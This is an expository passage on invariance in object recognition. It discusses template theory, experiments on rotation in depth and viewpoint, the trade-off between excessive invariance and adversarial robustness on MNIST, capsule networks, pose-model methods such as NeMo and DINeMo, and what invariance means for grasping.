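
In a row of four pixels that forms a loop, the dot products of the image (3, 1, 0, 0) with the template (1, 1, 0, 0) in its four positions are 4, 1, 0 and 3. If the image shifts by one pixel to (0, 3, 1, 0), they become 3, 4, 1 and 0, which are the same values in a different order. A different image, (3, 0, 1, 0), gives 3, 1, 1 and 3. The collection of values, regardless of order, therefore stays the same when an image shifts but differs between these two images. The largest value also differs, at 4 for the first image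 and 3 for the second, but the average is 2 for both.

One template isn't always enough, since the template (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 3, 1 and two zeros for both images. But the number of templates needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images to distinguish. The method also works for an image the system has never received, because shifting the image one way has the same effect on the dot product as shifting the template the other way. A system that has stored other patterns in many positions can therefore recognise a new pattern after a single example.

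The guarantee is exact for shifts, changes of size and rotations within the image. Rotation in depth is harder because it reveals surfaces that were hidden. The theory offers only approximate invariance to it, and the templates must come from similar objects. Stored views of many faces could help a system recognise a new face from the side, but they would not help with a new kind of tool. This restriction to similar objects agrees with the earlier proof about view-invariant measurements.

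### Rotation in depth without object models

In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) tested how well convolutional networks recognise objects rotated in depth. They rendered aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships from about 16 three-dimensional models per category. The images had seven levels of variation in size, position and rotation. At the third level, objects were rotated by up to 30 degrees in depth and up to 30 degrees in the image plane. In half the experiments, the objects appeared in front of random photographs.

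People saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then a patterned image meant to cut processing short. They chose one of the five categories for each picture. For each network, the experimenters trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of 1,500 pictures and tested it on 750 others.

Comparing raw pixels was enough at the lowest level of variation, but at the highest level its accuracy fell to chance (20%) when the background was a photograph. At that level, the 19-layer network VGG-19 did better than people, two other networks did about as well as people, and the remaining five did worse. Kheradpisheh and colleagues conclude that a system can be invariant to rotation in depth by using two-dimensional features, without building three-dimensional models of objects.

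This is good evidence that a network can sort these categories without built-in object models. It is weaker evidence about what the features contain, because the experimenters did not probe them for depth or surface orientation. The probing experiments showed that features computed from a two-dimensional image can encode depth.

The test also favoured the networks. The experimenters drew the training and test pictures at random from the same set of renderings, so a classifier trained on 300 pictures per category had seen about 19 pictures of each object model, at the same level of variation as the test. It could do well by interpolating between views it had seen of the same aeroplane. People had only a few practice trials and saw each picture too briefly to examine the object.

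The results for HMAX, a shallow network with mostly built-in invariance to position and size, are less encouraging for Poggio's theory. Anselmi and colleagues had cited HMAX as the theory's main practical support. On images with photographic backgrounds and the most variation, however, it scored barely above chance. Kheradpisheh and colleagues suggest that it failed because its templates are random samples from training images, so many are redundant or misleading. Anselmi and colleagues had also warned that networks of this kind can't fully deal with cluttered scenes.

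### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (With) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects from traffic-related classes and tested image classifiers on them in many orientations. The networks misclassified the objects in most possible poses. Networks have since improved a great deal, but Yinpeng Dong and colleagues reported in 2022 that small changes of viewpoint could still mislead both convolutional networks and transformers. They searched for the most harmful viewpoints, so their result does not show how often ordinary photographs cause such errors.

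In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which properties of a scene cause the most trouble. They collected 2,618 realistic three-dimensional models from 560 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their software can vary nine factors: the camera's distance, elevation, horizontal direction and roll; the light's direction (two angles) and strength; and the background's hue and saturation.

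They first checked that the networks could recognise the models. For each model, they searched for a combination of the nine factors that led to the right label. They found one for 98.6% of the models with AlexNet, and for 99.5% with both ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All three networks failed on five long objects, such as a train, but ViT-B/16 recognised them once the camera could come closer. So almost every later error concerns an object that at least one network can recognise from some view.

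For the main test, the experimenters used models from 100 classes and rendered each in 5,000 scenes, varying all nine factors at once. They ran 20 networks on the pictures and recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the correct class, "strawberry", scores 8 and the next-highest class scores 5, the margin is 3. A negative margin means an error. They then used regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the margin.

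Camera distance had the largest effect, and both distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for every network. Lighting mattered less. The margin dropped sharply for views from far above or below. Galella and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains too few pictures taken from such distances and angles.

But the effect of distance may have a simpler cause. The camera's distance ranged from about one to eight times the object's diameter. At eight diameters, the object covers only about a sixteenth of the area it covers at two, so the picture loses much of the detail, and even a system with perfect invariance to size could not restore it.

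The ranking also depends on the ranges that the experimenters chose, because each coefficient describes the effect of a typical change in a factor relative to the range used. If the camera had moved only between one and two diameters, distance would probably have mattered much less. Camera roll also had a considerable effect, but errors caused by turning the picture are not evidence that a network fails to represent three-dimensional shape, as with the failed point matches described earlier.

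Galella and colleagues did not test people, who would also struggle with some of these views. All 20 networks had learned only from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the results may not apply to networks trained on far larger collections. Networks with similar accuracy could also have different weaknesses. For example, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet had nearly the same accuracy but responded differently to background saturation and light intensity.

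An obvious remedy is to train on more viewpoints. Sabour's doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), objects that this treats only a symptom of the underlying problem. Adding viewpoints can still work if the training views cover the range that the network will encounter, as the 2015 experiment suggests, but covering that range becomes harder as the number of objects, poses and lighting conditions grows.

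### When the right answer changes

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too invariant to changes that matter for their task, as well as too sensitive to changes that don't. Model metamers that people cannot recognise are an example of excessive invariance.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance partly to cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers. For one image, this is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose every mug in the training set has a handle and no bowl does. A network that relies only on handles can raise p to 0.99, reducing the error to 0.01. Learning about the rest of the object's shape would then reduce the error by almost nothing, and the network will classify a bowl with a handle as a mug. Jacobsen and colleagues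 proposed a different training objective that encourages the network to use every feature relevant to the label.

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse because it trains a network to ignore all changes below a fixed size, including those that change the correct label. In a simple example, each picture is described by two numbers. The first measures the handle, and the object is a mug if this number is above 1 and a bowl otherwise. The second measures brightness, which doesn't affect the label. The table compares two classifiers on a mug with a handle of 3 and a brightness of 0. One gives the same answer for every change to this mug smaller than 1, and the other for every change smaller than 6.

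| Change to the picture | Correct label | Ignores changes below 1 | Ignores changes below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness rises by 5 | Mug | May be wrong | Right |
| Handle shrinks by 3 | Bowl | May be right | Wrong |

Enlarging the ignored region from 1 to 6 protects the classifier against the change in brightness but guarantees an error when the handle disappears. No intermediate size works, because any region large enough to include the change in brightness also includes the loss of the handle. The classifier should instead ignore brightness entirely and remain sensitive to the handle, which requires someone to know what changes matter.

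Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that finding a perfect measure of perturbation size is as hard as classifying the images. Such a measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so one could classify any image by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

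Changes of viewpoint create the same conflict. Two similar mugs photographed from the same side may differ in fewer pixels than two photographs of one mug from opposite sides. A network that ignored all pixel changes up to the size of those caused by a half turn would therefore confuse the two mugs.

### Handwritten digits that change class

Tramèr and colleagues tested this trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered pictures to look like a different digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An automatic method made each picture more like a similar one of another digit, and one researcher edited 50 more by hand. Forty people labelled the altered pictures. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

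One network comes with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct answer. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original label remains correct. The network agreed with people's labels on only 63% of the automatically generated pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. A classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same, because people saw a new digit in 37% and 88% of the pictures, respectively.

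Networks can become robust in this way because MNIST's pixels are nearly all close to black or white. A black pixel raised by 0.4 is still below 0.5, and a white pixel lowered by 0.4 is still above it. A network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 would therefore undo any permitted change, including a faint stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 for a human reader. MNIST's test images contain few faint strokes like this, so accuracy on them doesn't reveal the error.

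Ordinary networks had the problem too, but less severely. When people relabelled pictures with changes of up to 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with their labels 51% of the time, while five networks designed for robustness agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Some of those five were built to resist other kinds or sizes of change, but agreement also fell when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training improved agreement, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same difference between robust and ordinary networks in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

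Adversarial training could make a network's features more like human perception and still make its labels too stable close to each training image. The MNIST result therefore need not conflict with the finding that people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that such networks have less excess invariance. The MNIST result concerns the final label within a limited distance of each picture, while the metamer experiments compared features at intermediate layers and placed no limit on how different the images could be.

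Evidence for the same trade-off in photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a small bird with a pineapple can change an image no more in total than random noise that people would ignore. A network that ignores every change of that size will therefore misclassify some images. When they wrote, no network could resist such large changes to photographs.

### Keeping the pose

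A network can also give an invariant answer by recording an object's pose instead of discarding it. Sabour describes capsules, groups of numbers that each represent a part of an object and that part's position. The network uses fixed weights to predict the whole object's position from each part, and recognises the object if the predictions agree.

Suppose a face's centre lies 1 unit below the eyes and 2 units above the mouth. With the eyes at a height of 8 and the mouth at 5, both parts predict a centre at 7. If the face moves up by 10 units, both predict 17, so the predicted position is equivariant while the agreement is invariant. If the mouth were instead above the eyes, at 11, the predictions would be 7 and 13, and this disagreement would keep the network from mistaking jumbled parts for a face. A later version uses matrices to represent poses in three dimensions.

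According to Sabour, capsule networks can generalise to viewpoints not seen in training. But finding agreement between capsules takes repeated calculations, which made early versions too slow for large collections of realistic images. Those versions also needed at least one capsule for each type of object.

NeMo, a method by Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (not the Wang who developed VGGT), goes further by explicitly modelling each category as a three-dimensional mesh of surface points, each with its own feature vector. For a candidate pose, NeMo uses geometry to calculate where each visible point should appear in the picture. It then compares the point's vector with the network's features at that place and adjusts the pose to improve the match. To decide between a car and a bus, a system could fit both models and choose the one that matches better.

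Such a method can also allow for hidden parts. Suppose four points of a model should be visible, but a lamp post covers one. In the correct pose, the other three points score 0.9 each and the covered one scores 0.1, for a total of 2.8. A wrong pose in which all four score 0.75 would win with 3.0. But if the method can mark a point as covered and give it a fixed score of 0.5, the correct pose gets 3.2 and wins.

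In principle, the geometry also applies to poses that are not in the training pictures, provided the features of each surface point remain recognisable. The method therefore still depends on invariance, but only of the local features, because it gets their arrangement from the object model.

This approach needs a model of each category in advance, and NeMo's training also required photographs with labelled poses. *DINeMo* (2025) builds on DINOv2's features and does not need pose labels. On photographs of cars, its pose score was 10.5% higher than the best earlier method without such labels, and it closed 67.3% of the gap to methods trained with them. If the 10.5% means percentage points and both figures use the same score, the original gap was about 15.6 points and about 5 remain.

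When other objects partly covered the cars, *DINeMo* did much better than a ResNet-50 trained with pose labels. It came close to NOVUM, a related method also trained with pose labels. It matched corresponding points on different cars 10.7% more accurately than DINOv2 features alone, perhaps because the car model rules out matches that don't fit the rest of the car.

These results support using explicit models to estimate pose under occlusion, but they cover only cars and do not test whether the system can identify an object's category. ResNet-50 and DINOv2 were also trained on different images, so part of the advantage may come from better features. A fairer test would use the same features with and without the object model and measure how well each version names partly hidden objects in unfamiliar poses.

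### Naming an object and reaching for it

Recognition requires invariance only in the answer, which must not change when the correct label stays the same. The features themselves can vary. In the capsule example, every recorded position changes when the face moves, but the answer stays the same. Poggio's theory requires only that invariance make learning more efficient, and a system with enough examples might learn each view separately.

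Invariant features are sufficient for recognition only if they also differ between the categories that the task distinguishes. Features that can tell mugs from bowls, for example, may fail to tell one mug from another. Invariant features that meet this condition could well be enough for naming objects from familiar categories, and the experiment with cars and ships suggests that they are. For arbitrary unfamiliar objects, the earlier proof rules this out, and VGGT reached human-level scores by comparing the pictures with each other.

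Acting in space requires more than invariant features. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be 40 centimetres to the left or to the right of a robot's hand. A feature that is exactly invariant to the mug's position has the same value in both cases, so a controller that receives only this feature must send the hand to the same place. If it aims for the average position, the hand will miss by 40 centimetres every time. Grasping the mug also requires knowing which way the handle points, so a feature invariant to orientation would not be enough either.

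A machine that removes every mug from a conveyor belt at a fixed point needs only the object's label. For other actions, approximately invariant features may retain enough information about position for a controller to use, though how much it needs depends on the action. For example, a depth estimate of 1.2 metres for a mug 1 metre away counts as correct on the usual depth score, but a hand that relied on it would miss the mug.
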